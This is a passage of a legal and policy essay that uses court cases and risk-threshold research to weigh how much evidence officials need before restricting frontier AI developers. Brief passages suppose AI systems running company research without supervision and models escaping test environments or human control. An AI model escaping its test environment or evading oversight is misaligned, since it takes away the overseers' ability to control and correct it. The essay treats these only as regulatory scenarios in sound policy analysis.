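Supporters can also point out that officials could still act under the evidence rule. Weak evidence of a vast danger would justify questions, the answers might justify an audit, and the audit might justify something stronger. This is a good reply if the early steps really do require little evidence and if there is time to go through them all. If an information request took two months, an audit four and a contested order three, the whole process would take nine months. In that time, a developer whose progress had doubled in speed would make as much progress as it used to make in eighteen months, and more if the speed kept rising.

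The best reply, I'd argue on their behalf, would be to change what officials have to prove.

Nobody can offer clear and convincing evidence of a catastrophe that has not happened, much as no state could reliably have proved a patient's dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt in Addington. But officials might well be able to offer that evidence for an earlier development, such as AI systems doing most of a company's research without supervision. A legislature that feared a vast harm could have restrictions begin at an early development and still demand strong proof that the company had reached it. The size of the possible harm would then influence which development the law names, and officials would have to prove only that it had occurred.

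Legislators would have to know in advance which developments to name as triggers. If a danger arose in a way that no trigger covered, officials could use only information requests and audits, however large the danger was.

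## The case for acting on expected harm

Under the stakes rule, officials could do more than ask questions and order audits when they faced a vast danger that no legislator had foreseen, as long as the expected harm was large enough. Supporters point out that people weigh expected harm in many ordinary decisions. Most homeowners pay an insurance premium they can afford each year to protect against a fire they don't expect, because a fire would ruin them. American courts have used similar reasoning to judge carelessness since the 1940s.

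### A barge in New York harbour

On 4 January 1944, a tug's crew cast off a line between two rows of barges on the Hudson, and soon afterwards one row of six broke away from its pier. One of the six, the Anna C, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the bottom of the barge's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking, because its attendant had gone ashore the evening before. It sank with its cargo of flour.

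Judge Learned Hand wrote the opinion in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeals case about who should pay. Hand reasoned that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break loose, the loss L if it does, and the burden B of taking precautions. An owner who takes no precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand put no figures into the formula. He observed that crews were constantly moving barges in a crowded wartime harbour during short January days, so someone was likely to do the work carelessly. He therefore thought it fair to expect the owner to keep an attendant aboard during working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. He also considered the burden of this precaution, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night.

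This is the stakes rule used for the ladder, except that it treats a precaution as fully effective. But Hand was dividing up the cost of an accident that had already happened, whereas an AI regulator would be restricting a company that might never hurt anyone. Supporters of the stakes rule reply that paying damages afterwards works only if the company can afford them and someone is left to sue. No developer could pay for $100 trillion of harm, so someone has to do Hand's calculation before harm of that size occurs.

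### Leaded petrol

In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol over five years, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. The Clean Air Act allowed it to regulate any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health". Ethyl Corporation and other manufacturers argued that EPA had to prove actual harm. Ethyl's fallback argument was that EPA had to show that harm was at least probable.

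EPA knew that lead is poisonous in large amounts, that people absorb some of it from the air, and that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food, and small children swallowed flakes of old paint, so EPA did not know how much harm the lead in petrol was doing. Clear symptoms of poisoning usually appeared at 80 to 100 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. EPA set its warning level at 40, although scientists were unsure how that level affected people. Two laboratory studies had found that lead in the air added significantly to lead in the blood, but comparisons between cities showed no consistent relationship. EPA also suspected that toddlers were swallowing exhaust lead in household and street dust, but admitted that this was a hypothesis.

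In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit upheld limits on lead in petrol by five votes to four. The majority held that danger combines probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger the public as much as a greater risk of a lesser harm. They relied partly on a case about a mining company that was dumping asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns with drinking water. According to an unproved medical theory, swallowing the fibres caused cancer. Because cancer is so serious, another appeals court had ordered the company to stop within a reasonable time.

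The D.C. Circuit let EPA reason from trends, theory and imperfect data, but not act on "hunches or wild guesses". The judges noted that EPA had chosen to reduce lead gradually rather than ban it, and that before a ban it would have had to find that whatever replaced lead would not be just as dangerous. In a footnote they said their principle had to stay within "reasonable limits", and gave the example of a nuclear reactor accident that would have horrible consequences but was so improbable that regulators had needed to give it only minimal attention.

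Judge Wilkey, dissenting, argued that even if EPA had read the law correctly, it had picked the studies it liked without explaining why. For example, it gave no reason for leaving a survey of 1,935 people in seven cities out of its evidence on how many adults had too much lead in their blood. That survey found at most three people above the warning level. So even a court that accepts that severity counts may have to decide whether officials estimated the probability honestly.

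Later research found that lead damages children's brains at concentrations far below 40 micrograms, so EPA had underestimated the danger. This supports acting early, but only weakly, because people remember the precautions that proved right. When officials restrict something harmless, the feared harm doesn't occur, and they can easily believe they prevented it.

### Benzene

Two years after the lead decision, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) reduced the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It knew that benzene causes leukaemia at high concentrations, but had only one study suggesting an increased risk at 10 parts per million or less. Three of 594 workers at Dow Chemical had died of leukaemia, when researchers would have expected 0.2 deaths. The researchers did not regard this as proof, since all three had probably worked with other chemicals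 that might cause cancer. OSHA relied instead on a general policy of assuming that no amount of a cancer-causing substance is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and it set the limit as low as the industry could manage.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the limit by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually known as the Benzene case. Justice Stevens, who wrote the leading opinion, held that OSHA first had to find that the existing limit left workers at significant risk. He reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people don't consider driving or breathing city air unsafe. Thousands of workplace substances were known or suspected to cause cancer, and OSHA's assumption would have given it "unprecedented power over American industry". Stevens set no exact threshold. He suggested that a reasonable person might well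 consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant, but not a one-in-a-billion chance.

The two cases are easier to reconcile than they look, though people often cite them against each other. EPA had concluded that leaded petrol posed "a significant risk of harm". OSHA made no such finding and acted on severity alone, knowing only that cancer is terrible and that its probability might be above zero. The stakes rule would not have supported OSHA's action either, because Hand's formula requires an estimate of the probability of harm.

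The formula might even have favoured the industry. One of the industry's witnesses estimated that the lower limit would prevent at most one leukaemia and one other cancer death every six years. OSHA put the recurring cost at about $34 million a year. On these figures, each case prevented would cost more than $100 million, not counting $266 million of new equipment. OSHA rejected the witness's estimate but offered none of its own.

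In the Benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether OSHA also had to weigh costs against benefits. In 1981 the Court upheld limits on cotton dust that OSHA had set without doing so. American law can therefore be stricter than Hand's formula once a workplace risk is significant, because cost matters only if the industry could not bear it.

In a later dispute over cottonseed mills, the Labor Department found too little evidence of significant risk to justify lower exposure limits. According to a filing by the U.S. Department of Justice, medical experts unanimously recommended health checks for the workers, partly to find out how great the risk was. Health checks correspond to a low rung on the AI ladder, and the experts recommended them when there was too little evidence for a higher one.

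If a court applied the Benzene test to AI, officials could not suspend training merely because nobody can rule out a catastrophe. They would have to argue that the probability was high enough to matter. Supporters of the stakes rule can accept this, since their rule multiplies the size of a harm by its probability and cannot be applied without an estimate of that probability.

### Posner and Sunstein on catastrophe

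Lead and benzene had been poisoning people for decades, but Richard Posner, a federal judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, applied the same reasoning to disasters that have never happened. In *Catastrophe* (2004) he considered asteroid impacts, engineered plagues, runaway climate change and superintelligent machines. He argued that governments neglect such dangers because their probabilities are small or unknown, and because politicians gain little by preventing something that will probably not happen while they are in office.

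One of Posner's examples is a particle accelerator on Long Island. Some people had speculated that its collisions might create a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion, which he considered conservative, and supposed a one in 10 million chance of this disaster each year. The expected cost is then $60 million a year. That is too much to ignore in deciding whether to run an accelerator, but small enough that the benefits of the physics still matter.

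Posner's main condition is that officials count the costs of prevention, including the value of the research they would stop. When nobody can agree on a probability, he suggests working backwards from spending. A government that spends $10 million a year to prevent a loss of $100 trillion is behaving as if the money lowers the annual risk by at least one in 10 million. Officials can then ask whether that is believable, which is often easier than estimating a probability from scratch. He also suggests looking for a range of spending in which the benefits clearly exceed the costs, so that a government can act without knowing the ideal amount. For AI, this approach favours cheap measures such as information requests long before a suspension.

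The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes some versions of the precautionary principle, under which governments should regulate whenever an activity might cause serious harm. He objects that regulation might also cause serious harm, so anyone who applied the principle consistently could neither regulate nor refrain. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) and related essays, he defends a narrower principle for catastrophes. Officials should give an unlikely disaster its full expected value, because people tend either to dismiss small probabilities or to panic about them. Officials may also give the disaster more weight than its expected value, as buyers of insurance do, because a disaster that kills millions can destroy institutions that the survivors depend on.

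Sunstein sometimes goes further when nobody can assign probabilities, and lets officials choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But the worst case must be realistic, and the precaution must not cost too much or create a comparable disaster. A training suspension could easily fail the last test if it let a more reckless company take the lead.

### Risk limits for frontier AI

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) ask whether AI developers could work under the kind of numerical limits used in other dangerous industries. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a regulator or company will accept. For example, a threshold might rule out releasing a model if the release would add more than a set number of percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack that costs a given amount.

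Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, while a chance below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

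Some regulators are stricter about large accidents than expected deaths alone would require. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills 10 people, but 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100. The larger accident must be a hundred times as rare, although ten times as rare would be enough to keep expected deaths equal. Limits also vary widely among regulators, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year for accidents that kill 1,000 people.

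Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle because they set a limit on the harm itself. AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds, which are if-then commitments triggered by what a model can do. A company can set capability thresholds too strictly for one danger and too loosely for another without noticing. Risk thresholds let it express limits for hacking and for weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Having to name a limit beforehand also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate.

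They nonetheless advise against making risk thresholds the sole basis for decisions, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in society. A company that has to stay under a limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate, and outsiders would struggle to show that it was wrong because so much of it is judgment.

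Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk estimates indirectly, to help set capability thresholds. A regulator or company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the ways a model could cause the harm, estimate which capabilities would push the risk over the limit, and set the thresholds there. Day-to-day decisions would depend mostly on whether a model had reached those capabilities, which testers can check. A high risk estimate could also directly trigger duties, such as notifying the regulator or running more tests. This approach makes the two rules similar, because expected harm would help determine the thresholds and officials would then need evidence that a model had crossed one.

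Two years later, companies and officials still lack an agreed way to produce the estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on the best available methods. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers nevertheless calls for "state of the art" ones. Scores on capability tests can show that a model is able to help with an attack, but not how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do.

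The most developed method they describe, which Murray and colleagues published in 2025, does yield an expected harm. Analysts choose scenarios, such as a criminal group attacking companies with a model's help. They use past attacks to estimate how often such groups try, how often each step succeeds and how much damage follows. Experts then judge how a model with a given score on hacking tests would change each number, and a computer combines their answers thousands of times to produce a range for the annual damage.

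The results can depend heavily on assumptions that are hard to check. Most current risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if one underlying factor, such as the attacker's skill, decides all five. A regulator with a 10% limit would allow the AI model under the first assumption and restrict it under the second.

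Some of the workshop's organisers had earlier proposed drawing the causes of harm as a network and calculating the probability that a risk crosses a set limit. Standard networks of this type cannot represent feedback loops, such as AI research that speeds itself up. The 2026 attempt to harmonise company thresholds had a similar gap, since it estimated harm for cyberattacks but not for automated research. At present, a numerical limit could inform a decision about hacking, but a figure for automated AI research would be little better than the one-minute guess.

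### Waiting for a warning

Supporters of the stakes rule reply that better evidence may never arrive. Regulators usually learn how dangerous something is by counting the people it has hurt. If a harm can happen only once and nobody can undo it, there are no earlier victims to count, so a government that waits for strong evidence will act too late. The D.C. Circuit made a similar point about lead. Ethyl had objected that exhaust fumes, unlike plagues and hurricanes, were not known to cause disasters. The judges answered that an unprecedented threat has no past disasters to learn from, and that Congress had wanted to protect the public from having to learn about the danger through a disaster.

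The argument is correct about evidence of the harm itself, but near misses and small-scale harm might still give officials an earlier warning. Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to record such incidents to make risk estimates more reliable. Whether it is reasonable to wait depends largely on how likely a real danger is to give a clear warning while there is still time to act.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, D the loss that a restriction would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the restriction. Let q be the probability that a real danger gives a warning in time. Acting now costs C. If officials wait, and there are no false alarms, they should expect to lose

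p × (1 − q) × D + p × q × C

which is the harm they fail to prevent plus the cost of restrictions they impose after a warning. Suppose p is 2%, D is $5 trillion and C is $50 billion. If a warning never comes in time, waiting costs $100 billion and officials should act now. If a warning comes in time in 90% of cases, waiting costs only about $11 billion. The two choices are equally good when q is just over 50%.

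If the preventable loss is $50 trillion, officials should wait only if a real danger would give a timely warning at least 95% of the time. This is a stronger argument for acting early than the claim that warnings never come, because when the stakes are high enough, even a fairly reliable warning system is inadequate. In the model, if the preventable loss (D) is $5 trillion, each additional percentage point in the chance of a timely warning (q) saves about $1 billion, which would pay for many audits.

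Nobody knows q for AI. The model also assumes that a later restriction would be as effective as an early one and no more burdensome, which is doubtful if a developer's systems are improving quickly. Sunstein's work on irreversible harm supports some early action here, because a government can lift a temporary restriction but cannot reverse an extinction, and keeping a choice open may be worth some sacrifice. He adds that precautions can have irreversible effects too. By the end of a one-year suspension, a developer might have lost its researchers and its lead.

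### The costs of a restriction

A restriction can itself be very costly. Suppose advanced AI would eventually add 1% to the world's annual output. Delaying it by a year would then cost about $1 trillion, twenty times the $50 billion in the example above. With $5 trillion of preventable harm and no hope of a warning, the probability needed to justify acting now would rise from 1% to 20%. Comparing expected harm with only the developer's lost profits can therefore leave out most of the restriction's cost.

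A suspension might also pass the lead to a less careful company or country. Suppose it lowers the chance that the suspended developer causes a $100 trillion catastrophe by 1 percentage point, but raises the chance that a rival causes one by 0.4 points. The total risk falls by 0.6 points, which reduces expected harm by $600 billion. If the rival's chance rises by 1.4 points instead, the suspension increases expected harm by $400 billion. A catastrophe ten times as large would multiply both figures by ten, but it would not change whether the suspension raises or lowers the total risk. When officials are unsure which it would do, larger stakes give them no additional reason to impose it.

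If rivals carry on at the same pace when some developers are restricted, the world still gets most of the benefits of AI, along with most of the danger. The more the restrictions slow the whole field, the more benefits the world loses and the more protection it gains. Critics of restrictions often say both that the world would lose the benefits and that rivals would carry on regardless, but the more one of these is true, the less the other is. A careful estimate would use the same assumption about how far rivals would continue to calculate both the lost benefits and the avoided harm.

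Rivals can also distort the estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers may measure their own risk against what they expect competitors to do, each can excuse its recklessness by pointing to everyone else's. A regulator that always accepted this excuse would never restrict any developer.

The law on leaded petrol suggests a way to handle the risk that suspending AI work would move it to less careful developers. Before banning an additive, EPA had to publish a finding that its replacement would not be equally dangerous. Where such a finding was speculative, the D.C. Circuit was prepared to accept reasons and explanations instead of proof. An AI law could require a similar finding before a suspension, about where the work would go and how carefully people there would do it. Officials could hardly offer more than reasons and explanations about a rival's future conduct, especially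 a rival in another country.

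## Doctrines that let stakes lower the required evidence, down to a floor

Courts in several countries have adopted a position between the evidence rule and the stakes rule. Officials need less evidence when the stakes are higher, but they always need a minimum amount.

On the invented ladder, officials may suspend training when the probability of harm exceeds $180 billion divided by the stakes. Suppose a legislature adds a floor that bars suspension when the probability is below 5%. The floor matters only when the stakes exceed $3.6 trillion, because $180 billion is 5% of that amount. At stakes of $1 trillion, officials still need a probability of 18%. At $100 trillion, they need 5% instead of 0.18%.

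A floor can also apply to the weight of evidence. A legislature might let officials act on a 2% risk as long as that estimate rests on test results or records that somebody can check. Courts have set floors of both kinds, sometimes in the same judgment.

### The proportionality test

In Germany, and in many countries that have borrowed from German law, judges review restrictions on people's rights with the proportionality test. It has four steps:

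1. Legitimate aim. The state must be pursuing a purpose that the constitution allows. Preventing a catastrophe would easily qualify.
2. Suitability. The measure must help to achieve the aim, though it need not achieve it completely. A suspension that merely moved the research to a rival might fail here.
3. Necessity. There must be no milder measure that would work equally well.
4. Proportionality in the strict sense. The burden of the measure must not outweigh the protection it gives.

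Officials need some facts at every step, but judges decide how strong the evidence must be almost entirely at the fourth step. The suitability test is lenient. In its *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted that a police search of millions of records was suitable even though such searches produce useful leads in comparatively few cases. The necessity test is also lenient, because a measure fails it only if a milder one would be just as effective. An audit will rarely prevent as much harm as a suspension, so a suspension would usually pass.

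At the fourth step, German judges can strike down a measure even if it is suitable and necessary. They have also ruled that legislators may allow some very intrusive measures only once a suspicion or danger has reached a set level. These levels resemble the fixed thresholds of the evidence rule. But Slobogin's principle for police searches is based mainly on how intrusive a measure is, while the German judges also consider what it protects.

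### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy has written the fourth step as arithmetic. In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, Alexy argues that judges who balance two interests follow a formal scheme, much as judges who apply a rule follow the rules of logic. The scheme for balancing is the weight formula:

W = (I_i × W_i × R_i) / (I_j × W_j × R_j)

The top line describes the right the measure restricts, and the bottom line describes the interest it protects. I_i is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and I_j is how seriously the protected interest would suffer without the measure. W_i and W_j are how important the right and the interest are in general. R_i and R_j are how reliable the premises on each side are.

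Alexy scores intensity and importance as 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). Reliability is 1 if the premises are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. If W is greater than 1, the interference outweighs the protection and the measure is disproportionate.

The formula rests on two principles. The more a measure damages one interest, the more important it must be to protect the other. The more serious an interference with a right, the more certain its premises must be. *Una vez más*, an article in Spanish about the formula, reports that lawyers agree on the content of these "laws of balancing" but calls Alexy's mathematical version of them highly open to criticism.

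Suppose a judge applies the formula to a training suspension. The interference with the developer's freedom is serious (4), that freedom is moderately important (2), and the burden is certain because the order imposes it (1), so the numerator is 4 × 2 × 1 = 8. A catastrophe would be serious (4) and public safety is of the highest importance (4), so the denominator is 4 × 4 × R_j = 16 × R_j.

| Premises about the danger | R_j | Bottom line | W | Result |
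|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not evidently false | 1/4 | 4 | 2 | Suspension fails |
| Plausible | 1/2 | 8 | 1 | Tie |
| Certain | 1 | 16 | 1/2 | Suspension passes |

*Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* explains that an interference is disproportionate only if it outweighs the aim, so the measure stands if the two weigh the same. The legislature could therefore allow a suspension on plausible premises.

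Milder measures need less evidence. If an information request is a light interference, its top line is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, and it passes even when the premises are merely not evidently false. An audit, scored as moderate, comes to 4 and ties on the same premises. Under the formula, the required evidence therefore rises with the intensity of the interference, but only crudely, because three grades of intensity cannot separate four levels.

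The formula limits how much the stakes can count because its scale has a maximum. A disaster that killed 500 people and one that killed everybody would both be serious harms to an interest of the highest importance, so both would score 16 before the judge considered reliability. Under the stakes rule, the second would count about 16 million times as much as the first if each death counts equally. Under the formula, weak premises can divide the safety side's score by four, and a higher death toll cannot make up the difference.

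There is a good argument for some cap of this kind. Judges can justify sorting harms into three grades, even though they could hardly put a dollar figure on a catastrophe. A right would also protect people very little if the state could override it by describing a large enough threat. The German judges similarly warned in 2006 that the state's duty to protect people must not reduce proportionality to a test of whether measures are suitable and necessary.

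Alexy's particular cap is harder to defend. Suppose a judge added a fourth grade for catastrophes, scored 8. With premises that are merely not evidently false, the safety side would then score 8 × 4 × 1/4 = 8, and the suspension would survive on a tie. With a fifth grade, scored 16, it would pass outright. Changing the spacing between grades could also remove the cap. If the grades of intensity and importance were 1, 10 and 100 and reliability stayed as it is, the safety side would score 2,500 on the weakest premises against 1,000 for the other side, and the suspension would pass easily. The outcome depends on how steeply the harm scale rises compared with the reliability scale. Doubling both is a convention, so whoever picks the numbers also decides whether a suspension needs plausible premises.

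The formula also has no separate place for probability. Suppose officials estimate a 2% risk of catastrophe, and their estimate is as well founded as the dam inspector's. If their premise is that the project carries a 2% risk, the premise is reliable and scores 1. If their premise is that the project will end in catastrophe, it is at best not evidently false and scores 1/4. The suspension therefore passes under the first wording but not the second.

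### The sliding scale in German police law

To prevent harm, German police can generally restrict people's rights only when there is a danger, which traditionally means a sufficient probability that events will soon cause damage if nobody intervenes. Courts and scholars have read "sufficient" to require a lower probability when the possible damage is greater, a rule that sets no minimum probability if taken literally.

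After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German courts had to decide how far the threat of terrorism could lower the evidence police needed to search personal data. Some of the attackers had lived in Germany, and police wanted to find "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until they strike. In October 2001 a court in Düsseldorf ordered universities, residents' registration offices and the central register of foreigners to hand over data on men in their late teens to early forties. Police in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia received about 5.2 million records. They searched for current and former students who were Muslim and came from certain countries, and found 11,004 matches. Forces across Germany ran similar searches and put about 32,000 records into a national database, but they identified no sleepers.

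The state's police law required a "present danger", meaning that damage had begun or was almost certain to follow very soon. The local courts decided that a general possibility of terrorist attacks was enough because the damage from one would be so great. A Moroccan student at Duisburg University challenged their decisions.

The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in the student's favour, with two of the eight judges disagreeing. The majority kept the sliding scale and applied it both to how probable the harm must be and to how certain the underlying facts must be. Legislators may lower either requirement when the threatened interest is more important or the interference is less severe. But even when the threat is exceptionally grave, the judges wrote, "the requirement of sufficient probability cannot be dispensed with".

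The judges set the floor for this kind of search at a "specific danger". Police needed facts showing that damage was sufficiently likely in the particular case and in the foreseeable future. Signs that someone was preparing an attack would be enough, but the general threat of terrorism since 2001 was not. A danger that lasted for years could also qualify if facts supported it. The judges did not express the required likelihood as a percentage. They chose a level below "present danger" because a search of this kind would usually come too late once an attack was almost certain.

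The court based the height of the floor on how intrusive the search was. The search covered millions of people who had done nothing to attract suspicion, could combine sensitive information such as religion with other records, and risked stigmatising Muslims. Justice Haas dissented mainly on this point, considering the interference slight because the state already held the data and people remained effectively anonymous until the police had narrowed the list to fewer than a hundred. Haas would have let the required probability fall as the possible damage grew, and thought the lower courts had enough facts to find a danger.

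The judges required a specific danger before police could use the search, even though the search was a way of gathering information. Calling a measure in an AI law an "information request" would therefore not necessarily exempt it from such a floor. A short questionnaire would probably be exempt, but an order to copy every internal message at every AI company might not be.

Ten years later the same court reviewed a law that let the Federal Criminal Police Office fight terrorism by bugging homes, searching computers remotely and using undercover officers. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 20 April 2016*, the court accepted these powers in principle but found many provisions too loosely drafted, and gave legislators until mid-2018 to correct them.

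The judges set different floors for different powers. To bug a home, police need an "acute danger", a term that covers both the extent and the probability of the damage. For other deeply intrusive covert surveillance, an "impending danger" can be enough, even if nobody can yet trace how the damage would happen. Facts must normally show what sort of incident might occur, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and who is involved. For terrorism, the judges dropped the requirements about the type of incident and its timing, because terrorists often plan far ahead and act alone, and may have no criminal record. Police may act if a person's own conduct makes it specifically probable that they will commit an attack in the fairly near future. The judges' example is someone who enters Germany after attending a terrorist training camp. General experience, intuition and vague signs of possible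 danger are not enough.

A similar distinction could work for AI. If a developer's own records showed that its AI systems ran most of its research without supervision, officials would have facts pointing to that developer, even if they didn't know what would go wrong or when. An order against every developer because AI in general seems dangerous would be closer to the search for sleepers. The comparison is rough because these judgments protect homes and private lives, and courts would probably give a company's research less protection.

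Lawmakers can also extend a floor lowered for one danger to others. In February 2017, ten months after the second judgment, Bavaria's government published a bill that would have added the category "impending danger" to its police law. Heidebach (2017), in *Abstrakte Gefahr als Eingriffsvoraussetzung*, argued that the bill was unconstitutional because the state may normally restrict people's rights only when there is a specific danger.

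### Anonymous tips and naval sonar

American judges have considered whether a serious danger can make up for an unreliable source. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told Miami police that a young black man in a plaid shirt was carrying a gun at a particular bus stop. Officers found three young men there and saw no gun or suspicious behaviour. They frisked the one in the plaid shirt, who was 15, and found a gun in his pocket.

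The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the frisk was unlawful. The caller had described the boy's clothes and location correctly, but anyone passing the bus stop could have done that, and nothing suggested that the caller knew about a hidden gun. Finding the gun did not make the frisk lawful, because the police needed reasonable suspicion before they searched.

In their brief for the federal government in *State of Florida v. J.L*, Waxman, Robinson and colleagues had argued that the Court should weigh the nature and immediacy of a threat as well as the quality of the tip. They reasoned that an officer who approaches an armed man to talk may be shot, and one who follows him may be too late to stop a killing. They did not ask for an automatic exception for guns, and accepted that some tips would justify no response.

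The judges nevertheless treated the argument as a request for a "firearm exception" and rejected it. With such an exception, anybody could have an enemy searched by making a false call. The exception would also be hard to limit to guns. Several appeals courts had held that people carrying large amounts of drugs are likely to be armed, so police could soon claim the same power for tips about drugs. The judges added that Terry had already made an allowance for armed criminals by letting police frisk people on reasonable suspicion instead of probable cause, and they refused to drop the reasonable suspicion requirement too.

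The floor in *Florida v. J. L.* is therefore some sign that the informant's accusation is reliable, such as a correct prediction of movements that an outsider could not easily guess. The judges required this because nobody can question an anonymous caller or punish one for lying. Justice Kennedy suggested in his concurrence that police could often get better evidence of reliability by recording or tracing calls. If the same voice had been right about crimes on two successive nights, for example, a third call would deserve more trust.

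The Court left open whether the floor would hold for a much greater danger. It declined to say that a report of a bomb must be as reliable as a report of a gun, or that officers in airports and schools need as much information as officers elsewhere.

The floor may also be lower in practice than the doctrine suggests. Hochman Bloom (2025), in *The Emerging Firearms Hypocrisy of Terry*, points out that courts have let police count fidgeting, "furtive movements" and presence in a high-crime area toward reasonable suspicion. In July 2025 a federal appeals court held that suspecting someone of carrying a concealed gun does not by itself justify a stop, since carrying one is presumptively lawful. According to Hochman Bloom, the court then found reasonable suspicion based on the man's associations and arrest history. Judges also see a biased sample of searches, because people are rarely prosecuted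 when the police search them and find nothing.

A much higher floor applies when someone asks an American court to stop an activity before trial. The Navy was training sailors to hunt submarines with sonar off southern California, where at least 37 species of marine mammals live, and environmental groups sued because the sound might injure the animals. A federal appeals court upheld restrictions on the training, reasoning that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough if the groups had a strong legal case. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court called that standard too lenient. The Court set the floor at likely irreparable harm because an injunction is an extraordinary remedy that requires a clear showing, but it did not say what percentage "likely" means.

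The case gives AI developers less protection than this suggests. The judges decided it mainly on other grounds, finding that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any injury to the animals. They also considered it relevant that sonar was not "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects". The Navy had used it there for 40 years without a documented injury and had written a 293-page assessment. Automated AI research is much closer to being a new activity with unknown effects.

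Justice Ginsburg, who had written the opinion in J.L., dissented. She argued that courts have always been flexible about such orders and sometimes accept a lower likelihood of harm when the legal claim is very strong. Because the strength of the claim, rather than the size of the harm, makes up for the lower likelihood, her argument doesn't directly support acting on weak evidence when the stakes are high. She also thought the groups had met the stricter test, since the Navy's own assessment predicted 564 physical injuries and nearly 170,000 disturbances of the animals' behaviour.

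The U.S. Supreme Court was more lenient about the harm the Navy itself feared. The appeals court had called the Navy's fears speculative because it had never trained under the restrictions. The justices answered that defendants almost always lack such experience when someone asks a court to change their conduct, and they accepted the officers' predictions. A developer facing a suspension could ask for similar trust in its forecasts of lost research. Legislators who want emergency orders like those in some AI bills would have to decide whether officials must show that harm is likely, and whether the developer must show that its losses are likely.

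### Hypothetical risk in European law

The European Union has a much lower floor for measures that protect public health. It banned an antibiotic in animal feed out of concern for human health, and the manufacturer, Pfizer, sued. Pfizer argued, among other things, that officials had assessed the risk badly and misapplied the precautionary principle. The judges rejected all of the company's claims in 2002, according to a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme.

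*Precautionary Principle*, an article on the court's case law, quotes the rule from the judgment. Officials can act without conclusive scientific evidence that a risk is real or that its effects would be serious, but they cannot act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk" or on scientifically unverified conjecture. Before relying on the precautionary principle, they must carry out a risk assessment to estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

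The judges set this floor for the quality of the evidence but set no minimum probability of harm. EU institutions decide how much risk the public should accept, but without an assessment, officials could not know whether a product exceeded that level.

An AI measure could fail the Pfizer test if officials had only a theoretical argument that machines smarter than people would escape control. It would be more likely to pass if they could also show that current models had escaped test environments, and if they had used those incidents to estimate the danger from more capable models.

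### What a floor forbids

A floor sometimes stops officials from doing what they would do under the stakes rule. In the earlier case of a 2% chance of a $100 trillion harm, a suspension would avert $500 billion more expected harm than a deployment restriction and cost $45 billion more. With a 5% floor on suspensions, officials would therefore forgo a net benefit of $455 billion. At a probability of 4.9% they would forgo about $1.2 trillion, but at 5% they could suspend training immediately, a jump that comparing costs and benefits alone would not justify.

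Defenders of a floor can reply that officials don't know that the probability is 2%. When the evidence is thin, many estimates are badly wrong, and officials are more likely to hear about the ones that are too high, because the cases that reach them are mostly those that somebody finds alarming. Suppose the true probability averages 0.1% in the cases where thin evidence produces an estimate of 2%. A suspension would then avert only a further $25 billion of expected harm at a further cost of $45 billion, and officials would reject it even under the stakes rule.

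An official who could make that correction would not need a floor. So the reply supports binding officials who can't or won't make it, but it does not show that expected harm is the wrong thing to measure or that the floor should be 5%.

Another reply, drawn from the reasoning in J.L., is that if a large enough danger could justify a suspension without reliable evidence, anyone who wanted a suspension would only have to allege such a danger. Rival companies would have an obvious motive, and they could accuse a competitor anonymously with almost no effort or risk. Requiring evidence that officials can check makes false accusations harder, and an accuser cannot avoid that requirement by exaggerating the harm.

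The objection is strongest against a floor set as a minimum probability, like the 5% in the example, which forbids a suspension even when the 2% estimate is as well founded as the dam inspector's. A floor on the weight of evidence, like the ones in J.L. and Pfizer, would allow that suspension but forbid one based on a guess. It would hinder officials less when they have good reason to act, and it would still protect developers from rumours. Courts could also apply it more easily, since judges could ask what facts officials had without deciding whether a probability was 4% or 6%.

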